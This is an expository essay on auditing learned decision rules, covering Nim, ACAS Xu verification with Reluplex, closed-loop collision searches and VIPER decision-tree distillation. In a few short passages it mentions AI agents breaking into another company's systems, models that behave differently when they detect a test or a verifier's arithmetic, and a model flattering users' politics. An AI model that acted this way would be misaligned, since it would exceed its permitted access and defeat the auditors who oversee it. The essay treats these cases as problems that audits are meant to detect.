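# Auditing the decision rules of learned systems without knowing how they were derived

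## What a compressed decision rule is and what an audit of one can ask

A compressed decision rule is a mapping from situations to decisions, stored in a trained model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The mapping condenses something larger, such as a long search, an optimisation or years of records. For example, a chess network can condense a chess engine's search, and a hospital's risk model can condense the histories of thousands of patients. The model returns its decision immediately and contains no record of where the rule came from.

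An audit assesses a system against stated expectations and is done by someone with defined access to the system. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, write that the auditor must report selection rates, scores and impact ratios by sex and ethnicity. These requirements, which are enough for only some purposes, don't include an explanation of how the tool arrived at its rule.

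### A game, a search and a network

In a game of Nim with three heaps of up to seven tokens each, two players take turns removing any number of tokens from one heap, and whoever takes the last token wins. A short program can solve the game by search. From any position, it tries every legal move, then every reply, and so on to the end of the game, and it marks a move as winning if the opponent has no winning reply. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, for example, taking two tokens from the heap of three wins. The game has 512 positions, including the one with no tokens, and the player to move has a winning move in 448 of them.

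The programmer then lists those 448 positions with the move the search chose for each, trains a neural network on the list, and deletes the search program. The remaining network is a compressed decision rule.

A neural network is a function made of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, so it computes max(0, w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ + b). Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the simple example max(0, 2x + 1), which is 3 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −2. A ReLU unit is active when its sum is above zero and inactive otherwise. A unit's activation is its output for a given input. A network's parameters are its weights and biases. A Nim network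 with nine inputs (three binary digits per heap), 64 hidden ReLU units and 21 outputs (one for each possible removal) has 2,005 parameters.

Training sets those numbers. It starts from random values, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the listed moves and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The Nim network is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, in this case 21. It is also a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state of an environment.

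*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same recipe at a very different scale. The team used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion scores and took some 8,864 days of computation on a single processor. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores. A few lines of ordinary code turn such a network into a policy by running it on each legal move and playing the one with the highest predicted score, and an auditor of the policy has to count that code as part of it. The largest network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against humans without any explicit search. In the team's own tournament, it rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the Stockfish setting that had produced the scores.

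Copying a search into a network provides generalisation as well as speed. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that a search plans well from one state but learns nothing that carries over to others, whereas a network can learn things that do. However, the network is exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in training or testing and those it receives in use. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024), which also replaces a slow search with a network, warns that in deployment the network may reach states very unlike its training states and return unreliable decisions. A Nim network trained only on heaps of up to five would face this problem on its first heap of seven.

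### Two senses of derivation

"How was this decision derived?" can refer to the process that produced the rule, which includes the search program, the list of positions and the training run. It can also refer to the steps behind one decision, meaning what happens inside the network between the input 3, 4, 5 and the answer. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls the first development and the second mechanism, terms borrowed from the biologist Niko Tinbergen's questions about animal behaviour. The original search program decided by examining lines of play, but the network examines none, so its steps must be different, and nobody designed them.

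The parameters do not record the training data or the training process in readable form. The training list contained positions and moves, but not the variations that made each move a winning one. Every training step then added a small correction to the same 2,005 numbers, and only the totals remain. Reasoning forward from the training process does not help much either, because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same training data or the same training procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness.

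Anyone who holds the parameters can print the steps behind one decision, down to every multiplication and addition that leads from the position to the move. But no line of the printout carries a label such as "the second heap is too big". In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical operations that carry out the algorithm. They argue that people know essentially everything about a neural network's operations but still lack its algorithm.

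Some systems do produce something that looks like a record, called a reasoning trace or, in language models, a chain of thought. It consists of the intermediate steps that a model writes out before a decision. The trace may describe the steps behind that one decision, but an auditor has to check it like any other claim. It does not describe the process that produced the rule.

### What the auditor may see

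The terms for access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe the kinds of access below in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and call the last one outside-the-box access.

| Access | What the auditor has | In the Nim example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submits inputs and sees outputs, nothing else | Sends positions, receives moves |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as output probabilities | Sees the scores of all 21 moves |
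| White-box | Can read and change parameters and internal activations | Holds the 2,005 numbers and can switch units off |
| Training data and documents | Data, source code, records of development | Holds the list of 448 positions, perhaps the search program too |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that black-, grey- and white-box access are nested, while access to data and documents is separate. An auditor can have every parameter of a system and know nothing about its training, or the reverse. Authors also define these terms differently. Cen and Alur include source code and the training procedure in white-box access, so readers cannot tell from the label alone what an auditor had access to.

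In practice, outsiders mostly get black-box access at the developer's discretion, and even a serious incident has not changed this. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. The benefit of more access depends on the task, and Goyal and colleagues find that it is greater for detecting lies than for estimating unfairness between groups.

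Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the necessary minimum, since it gives evidence about the specific model in use and the same test can serve many systems. Casper and colleagues say that it is not enough for rigorous work, which is compatible with that view. But Cen and Alur also write that results from black-box audits of AI are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) dispute this in *Fade to grey*, arguing that an auditor can no longer assume it. They cite the diesel cars that lowered their emissions when they detected a test. Their argument is stronger, at least where the auditor sends queries to a server that the operator controls. An auditor with a copy of the model can rule out the operator swapping models behind the server, though a model may still respond differently to inputs that look like a test.

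### Four questions that are easy to confuse

*Is this output correct?* This question concerns one input and one output, and answering it requires a standard from outside the network. For Nim, an auditor can rerun a search or use the rule that the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901: write the heap sizes in binary, add each column without carrying, and leave the opponent a total, called the nim-sum, of zero. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, taking two from the heap of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which in binary are 001, 100 and 101. Each column holds an even number of ones, so the move is correct, even if the network guessed it.

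*Does the rule satisfy a stated property on all inputs?* A property is a precise statement about inputs and outputs that a system either satisfies or violates. "In every position with a winning move, the network plays a winning move" is a property that amounts to complete correctness, but few real tasks allow such a full specification. Albarghouthi observes that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in an image, so nobody can prove that a network does it, but one can still state partial requirements, such as that a tiny change to the image must not change the answer. In Nim, when exactly two unequal heaps remain, removing one entirely lets the opponent win, so an auditor may require that the network never does so. This requirement covers 126 positions and leaves all the others unexamined.

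*What rule is it?* Here the auditor wants a description of the mapping that a person can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a description that yields the same outputs as the model from one that also matches its internal steps, and the gap between them is wide. A network that plays all 448 positions correctly might compute something like a nim-sum, or might have stored the positions piecemeal. Bouton's rule reproduces its winning moves in either case. (The network still needs some habit for choosing where several moves win.)

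One common way to get a description is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, such as a short list of if-then tests. Its fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which it gives the same decision as the original. A surrogate that disagrees on 20 of the 512 positions has a fidelity of 96% if every position is equally likely, but its fidelity may be much lower on the positions that real games reach. Fidelity also doesn't measure how good the surrogate's decisions are. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) reports networks for the board game Hex that were trained to imitate 100,000 moves chosen by a search and failed to predict the search's choice about 47% of the time. After training on three more batches of that size, one of the networks won 87 of 162 games against the search.

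An audit can ask why a system has one rule rather than another. Suppose that with heaps of 4, 5 and 6, where three different moves win, one in each heap, the Nim network plays in the leftmost heap, and that it does the same in every such position. A black-box auditor can notice this habit, and a white-box auditor may find the weights responsible. But the network has the habit because the search program tried the heaps from left to right and kept the first winning move it found, and an auditor would need the program, or a note about it, to know that. People use "why" to ask both about the process that produced a rule and about the steps behind one decision, and here it means the first. Research on the insides of networks has mostly dealt with the mechanisms themselves, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) treats how and why they form in training as largely open.

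An auditor can answer the questions about a rule's correctness and properties without knowing how it was derived, provided someone can define "correct". If nobody can, the process that produced the rule may be the best clue to what has gone wrong.

### Testing, proof and explanation

Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with a standard. One bad answer shows that a property fails, but good answers show that it holds only if they cover every input. Casper and colleagues make the general point that a finite number of queries to a black box guarantees nothing without further assumptions. The small Nim network has few enough inputs to test them all. A board of 20 heaps with up to 15 tokens each has 2⁸⁰ positions, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 38 million years.

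The further assumption is usually that untested inputs resemble tested ones, and Nim is a case where that can fail. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, trained a network on a million examples from that 20-heap board. It did poorly at finding the move that restores a nim-sum of zero, although the calculation is easy for anyone who knows it. It learned the task when it was also given the previous position. Earlier work that Riis cites found that self-play programs did worse on larger boards. So success on small boards is weak evidence that a network has learned Bouton's rule.

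A proof establishes that a property holds for every input in a stated range, even if the range contains infinitely many inputs. For example, if x is any number from 0 to 1, the ReLU unit max(0, 2x + 1) is always active, because 2x + 1 is at least 1. Its output therefore equals 2x + 1 and lies between 1 and 3. Testing individual values of x could not have established this for the whole range. For whole networks, a program does the reasoning. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that either proves a property or returns an input that violates it. This is difficult because each ReLU unit may be active or inactive, so 64 units allow up to 2⁶⁴ combinations. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as networks grow. Some faster methods push a whole range of inputs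 through the network at once and overestimate the possible outputs, so they may fail to prove a property that is true. A proof also covers only the property as written, which may leave out something that matters.

An explanation describes how the network gets from input to output. A good one lets the auditor predict behaviour on broad classes of untested inputs, so Casper and colleagues argue that it can be evidence that a kind of failure is absent. Their example is a language model that may flatter its users' politics. Tests can support the claim that it doesn't only by collecting conversations in which it did not. An auditor with white-box access can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the model's internal activations, to detect whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can detect this, the model has little to base such flattery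 on.

That inference is weaker than a proof, because a failed probe may only mean that the auditor chose a poor one. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat their own probe results as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

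## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked against written properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, the system advises whether to turn, in which direction and how sharply. Its developers computed this advice in advance and stored it in a huge table, which they compressed into a set of small neural networks for an early prototype. Engineers can state in numbers what these networks should do in at least some situations, so the networks have become a standard test for programs that prove properties of neural networks.

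### From a table to 45 networks

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes how the table was made. The developers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action taken and chance. Each state has seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn required), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The developers used dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones, to score each advisory in each state, weighing the risk of collision against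 the disruption of needless alerts.

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers removed states where neighbouring scores hardly differed, which left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. The reduced table still took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for storage on aircraft hardware. Julian and colleagues trained a single 2.4-megabyte network, with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, to predict the five scores from the seven inputs.

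In many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a network can predict every score closely and still pick the wrong advisory. During training, the team therefore penalised an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. With this change the network kept 90 to 94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72 to 74% without it.

To shorten the computation, the developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones. Each handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time to loss of vertical separation (nine values). It takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and returns five scores. The lowest score marks the best advisory. Each network has 13,305 parameters. The 45 together have about as many as the single network had, but only one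 runs at a time.

### Proof by splitting cases

Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on these 45 networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, too many to try one by one. A much smaller network can show why these combinations matter and how a solver can check only a few of them.

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x between 0 and 3, and the auditor wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The method that requires the least computation calculates the range of each unit's output from the range of its input. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 3. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 2, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 2. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3, which is true but too loose to prove the property. The method doesn't account for both units depending on the same x, so it allows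 y = 3, which would require x to be 3 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second.

Splitting into cases avoids this. The first unit needs no split, because x is never negative and ReLU(x) is simply x. The second unit has two cases:

- If it is inactive, x is at most 1 and ReLU(x − 1) is 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1.
- If it is active, x is at least 1 and ReLU(x − 1) is x − 1. Then y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

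Every x in the range falls under one of the two cases, so y is at most 1 throughout.

Reluplex organises this reasoning as a search for a counterexample:

1. It writes the network as linear equations, with two variables for each ReLU unit, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out. It adds the allowed input ranges and the opposite of the property, in the example y > 1.
2. It looks for values that fit all of this, using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. At this stage a pair of variables may break the ReLU rule, with −2 going in and 5 coming out, say.
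3. It repairs the broken pairs one at a time and narrows the range of each variable as it goes. A unit whose input turns out to be always positive or always negative needs no split.
4. If the same pair needs repair five times, it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case and works on each separately.
5. It closes a case when the ranges contradict each other. If every case closes, there is no counterexample and the property holds. If it finds values that fit everything, they are a counterexample.

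On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often needed to split only about a tenth of the units to settle all the others. It answered each of eight easy questions about the networks in at most 93 seconds, while two general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Z3, answered none within four hours each.

### Ten properties and their verdicts

Katz and colleagues then wrote ten properties, some for nearly all the networks and some for just one. The hours in the table don't include time spent on the undecided cases.

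| | Property | Networks | Verdict | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
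| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away but slower: same requirement | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11.1 |
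| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

That is 171 checks, of which Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and left five undecided.

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. This bias is deliberate, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that after a weak right turn the policy favours further right turns to reduce reversals. An auditor who did not know this would have reported 35 faulty networks. For this property, knowing how the rule came about changed the verdict by showing that the property was wrong.

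Someone has to know enough to write the properties. Reluplex has five authors, two of whom, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on the compression. An outside auditor would rarely have that kind of help. Some properties require no knowledge of aviation. For example, a small change in the inputs must not change the advisory. Katz and colleagues checked this around five points in one network. At one of these points, changes of up to 0.05 per input could alter the advisory, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. Someone must still decide how large a change should leave the advisory the same, and Katz and colleagues expect the answer to differ from point to point.

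The properties also cover only a small part of the input space. In property 3, "directly ahead and approaching" means a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an angle within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the own aircraft and 960 for the intruder. These conditions cover about one forty-millionth, by volume, of the inputs a network accepts.

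### Collisions that the properties did not rule out

None of the ten properties requires that the aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether they do by connecting the networks to a model of the aircraft's motion. Every second, the appropriate network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns accordingly, and the new positions become the next inputs. This is called closed-loop analysis, as opposed to open-loop analysis, which examines single decisions.

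The analysis assumes conditions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the own aircraft follows every advisory at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real encounters are harder, so a failure under these conditions can't be blamed on sensor error, a delayed response, or changes in speed or in the intruder's course. The two aircraft start more than 10 nautical miles (60,760 feet) apart, and the system fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally while at the same altitude.

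Bak and Tran worked backwards from all possible near-collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the network gives the advisory that leads to the near-collision. To make the states countable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the network. They repeated this step until they found no earlier states, which meant the group was unreachable, or got back to the starting distance, which meant that with the rounding, some encounter ends in a near-collision. They replayed any such encounter without the rounding to see whether the original networks also fail.

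They usually did, and the search found such encounters in less than a minute. In one, the own aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast. The own aircraft turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but this is too late to avoid a near-collision. A longer range might fix that. In a second, more worrying encounter, the intruder approaches from behind and the own aircraft is already moving out of its path when the networks turn it back into that path. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These values represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

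The proofs did not exclude these encounters because an open-loop property constrains one output, while a collision results from a long series of outputs together with the laws of motion. An advisory that looks reasonable by itself can be part of a series that ends in a collision. At the speeds property 3 specifies, for example, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the own aircraft sideways by about 22 feet in that time. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass well within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. A network can satisfy property 3 and still have steered the aircraft into that position.

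Random testing would have found some of these failures but not the most surprising ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average, and the own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in any of them. The backward search found a near-collision in which it flew at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one batch in fourteen contained a near-collision.

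The same method also proved that no near-collision is reachable, but only for an own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It covers the system with rounded inputs, so it would apply to a real aircraft only if the developers built the rounding in. The original networks fail at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

Reluplex requires white-box access because it analyzes every weight. Bak and Tran's search only requires running the networks, so an auditor with black-box access and a model of the aircraft could have done it. The earlier audit had enough access, but it did not examine how the networks behave in closed loop with the aircraft. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed the closed-loop problem as a common benchmark because researchers still mostly checked the networks alone.

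### Faster verifiers and larger networks

Verifiers soon became much faster. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) reports checking one ACAS Xu property in 148 seconds, where Reluplex had no answer after 48 hours. The improvement comes from carrying formulas through the network instead of only ranges. In the small example above, even if x lies between 1 and 3, ranges alone give −1 to 3 for y. If the method keeps the formulas x and x − 1, x cancels and y is exactly 1.

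Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) refined this idea in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. When a unit may be either active or inactive, their tool Neurify bounds its output between two straight lines. It checks the two cases separately only for the units that most affect the result. Neurify settled property 7 in 564 seconds. Across the ten properties and five further ones, it completed 178 checks, with 141 proofs, 37 refutations and no timeouts.

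Larger networks were harder to verify. Wang and colleagues also tested a network that steers a car from camera images, with 30,000 inputs and more than 10,000 ReLU units. They checked whether the steering angle stays within 30 degrees of the original when every pixel may change slightly. Neurify proved this for five of ten images when each pixel could change by at most 1 brightness level, and ran out of time on the rest. It proved the property for one image when the limit was 2 levels.

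Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 benchmarks, from the ACAS Xu networks to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Listing a benchmark means only that teams may attempt it. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, since one benchmark has networks of up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Still, all the listed networks are much smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters.

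The ACAS Xu networks remain in the competition, with 186 checks and six hours for all of them, or just under two minutes each. In 2026 the organisers added two ACAS Xu benchmarks in a new format that can express comparisons between several runs or several networks. This matters for requirements such as "similar inputs always get similar scores", which Katz and colleagues could prove only for small networks because it doubles the number of units. (Researchers have also looked for easier routes, such as proving properties of a decision tree that copies the network, or starting the proof from a reading of the network's mechanism.)

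### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

A proof of this kind usually concerns exact numbers, but computers work with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1.

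Rounding errors can make a verifier give wrong answers. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers, measured the accumulated error at intervals, and acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct answer. Wang and colleagues report that a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples to property 2 for two networks that satisfy it. An auditor can catch a false counterexample by running the network on it. False proofs are harder to notice, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a method for finding inputs that expose them in two verifiers.

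Even a flawless verifier may prove a property of a function that differs from the one running on the aircraft. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately built networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Nothing suggests that the ACAS Xu networks behave this way, so the result matters most to an auditor with reason to distrust the supplier. If the supplier is honest, the main danger is that rounding differences change the advisory on inputs where two advisories have almost the same score.

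Such borderline cases also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers computed the output themselves in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this output is also rounded and that a close case could turn out differently on another machine. If the test machine rounds in the same way as the one on the aircraft, Bak and Tran's search avoids part of the problem, because it runs the networks instead of analysing them.

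### What the original table adds

Auditors of ACAS Xu can compare the network with the table, whereas most auditors of a learned rule have nothing to compare it with. Julian and colleagues compared the best advisory of their single network with the table's in every state and found a difference in 2.07% of them, about 2.5 million states. In the terms used for surrogates, the network's fidelity was about 98%. The differences show an auditor where to look and help to interpret a refutation. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network and the table disagreed. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers decided to retrain the network.

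Comparing the network with the table checks only the states listed in the table. For states in between, the original system uses the nearest entry, while the network computes a new answer. A proof over whole ranges of inputs is more useful there because it covers those states too.

A disagreement with the table isn't necessarily the network's mistake either. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely they are, the near-collision probability was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network. Julian and colleagues show one encounter in which the table advises a left turn too late, then switches direction, and the aircraft ends up in a near-collision. With the network, the aircraft turns left slightly earlier and passes safely in front of the intruder. An auditor who counted every departure from the table as an error would have faulted the earlier turn. The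 team warns that its simulations concentrate on near misses, so the network's advantage may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

The table could also contain errors that the network copies. It depends on the developers' model of how aircraft move and on the penalties they assigned to collisions and alerts. *Case Study*, a project page on verified avoidance manoeuvres, describes a theorem about which manoeuvres are safe and discusses cases where the theorem conflicts with the advice of one version of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

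The table would be most useful for deciding what to repair. An auditor could replay the encounter in which the networks turn the aircraft back into the intruder's path, using the table instead of the networks. If the table makes the same turn, retraining on it will not help and the developers have to compute a new one. If it doesn't, the compression introduced the fault. Either way, the networks are unsafe in that encounter, which Bak and Tran could establish without the table.

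## Decision trees copied from neural policies

Reluplex and its successors prove properties of a network directly, which gets harder as networks grow. An auditor can instead copy the network's policy into a decision tree and prove properties of the tree. A decision tree is a series of threshold tests that ends in a decision. In the standard cart-pole exercise, for example, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A very simple tree could test whether the pole leans right, then push right if it does and left if it doesn't. This tree has three nodes: one test and two leaves, which hold the decisions.

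Trees are easier to check than neural networks because each leaf gives the same decision throughout a region with straight boundaries. Checking a single decision by a tree with 100 leaves involves only 100 cases, far fewer than for an ACAS Xu network. Most neural policies for control tasks come from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the lack of rigorous guarantees for such policies a major barrier to their deployment.

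Copying a neural policy into a decision tree is called policy distillation. The tree is a surrogate for the network, so the auditor has to find out how far a proof about the tree also applies to the network.

### How VIPER makes the copy

The simplest way to copy a policy is to run the network, record each state with the action it chose, and train a tree on the records. But this exposes the tree to distribution shift, because a single mistake can lead to a state that the network would never have reached and that the records don't cover. An older method called DAgger deals with this by collecting states from the copy's own runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on DAgger and called their algorithm VIPER. It works as follows:

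1. Run a controller for several episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round the controller is the network, and in every later round it is the latest tree.
2. Query the network for its action in each recorded state, and add these pairs of states and actions to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state a weight that reflects how costly a mistake there would be. The weight is V(s) − min Q(s, a). Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards, and V(s) is the total reward from following the network throughout.
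4. Draw a new training set from the data, picking states in proportion to their weights, and train a tree on it.
5. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that did best in validation.

Suppose that in one cart-pole state, pushing left is worth 100 and pushing right is worth 99, so the state's weight is the difference, 1. In another state the pole is about to fall, and pushing right is worth 100 while pushing left is worth 0, so the weight is 100. The second state is a hundred times as likely to be drawn, so the tree learns to get it right even if that means making mistakes in the first.

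Bastani and colleagues give an example in which counting disagreements would pick the wrong copy. A corridor has a large reward just below a cell near its left end and a very slightly smaller one at its right end. The original policy starts in the middle, moves left to that cell and steps down. A copy that always moves left has high fidelity, since it agrees with the original in every cell but one, but it never steps down and so earns nothing. Always moving right earns nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the original almost everywhere.

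Bastani and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a more general version of the algorithm. Over an episode of T steps, the copy's expected reward falls short of the network's by at most T times the weighted training error, plus a small term. The proof requires a convex loss function, which trees don't have, so for trees VIPER is a heuristic. A later proof about a finished tree still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the tree was produced.

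VIPER needs grey-box access to the network. It uses the network's action in any state and either its reward estimates or its action probabilities, but not its parameters. It also needs a simulator in which to run the trees.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved about the trees

Their most complete proof concerns a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a ball bounces off the walls and the player must stop it from falling past a paddle at the bottom. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in simulation. The team wanted to prove that the tree never loses. Since a game can go on forever, they proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, a result that can be applied repeatedly. They wrote the ball's motion and the tree's tests as linear conditions and passed them to the solver Z3.

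Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The team could fix this by either adding a test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail in that situation, so the copying had introduced the fault. But Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network fails somewhere else.

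For cart-pole, a tree with three nodes earned the maximum reward. The team used Z3 to prove that the pole stays close to upright, but only for the first ten steps and with a linear approximation of the cart's motion. They then checked stability, which requires the system to settle at its target, not just keep the pole up. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward had only required that the pole not fall. An auditor could have established this instability without knowing the reward. To get a stable tree, the team copied a different controller, calculated from the equations of motion, and proved the tree stable in a small region around the target.

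The equations of motion for the original Atari version of Pong aren't available, so the team checked only how far the inputs can change before the tree changes its action. This check took less than three seconds for each of five states. On a network trained for the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree has 769 nodes and earned a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, whereas the network it copies works from the screen image. Anyone using the tree would need another program to extract those numbers, and the check doesn't cover that program.

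### Where a proof about the tree stops applying to the network

Suppose an auditor proves that a tree never chooses a forbidden action. The proof also covers the network in every state where it chooses the same action as the tree, but gives no information about the network in other states. A proof about whole episodes, such as that the tree never loses a game, covers the network only until its first disagreement with the tree, because from then on the network may be in states that the tree would never have reached.

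In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated grid with 14 substations by choosing among 219 switching actions. They then trained a decision tree on the network's choices in states where at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. The tree has 100 leaves, and no decision takes more than 18 tests. It agrees with the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states, and in 99.9% if the three highest-ranked actions count.

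If agreements between the tree and the network were independent, ten successive decisions would all match with probability 0.783¹⁰, or about 8.7%. This is only an illustration, because successive states of a grid resemble each other. If the ten states were practically identical, all ten decisions would match 78.3% of the time. If the disagreements were evenly spaced, about one in every five decisions, no run of ten would match. The 78.3% figure also comes from stressed states that the network reached, and the tree reaches different ones when it is in control. An auditor who wants to know how long the two keep agreeing has to run them and count the consecutive matches.

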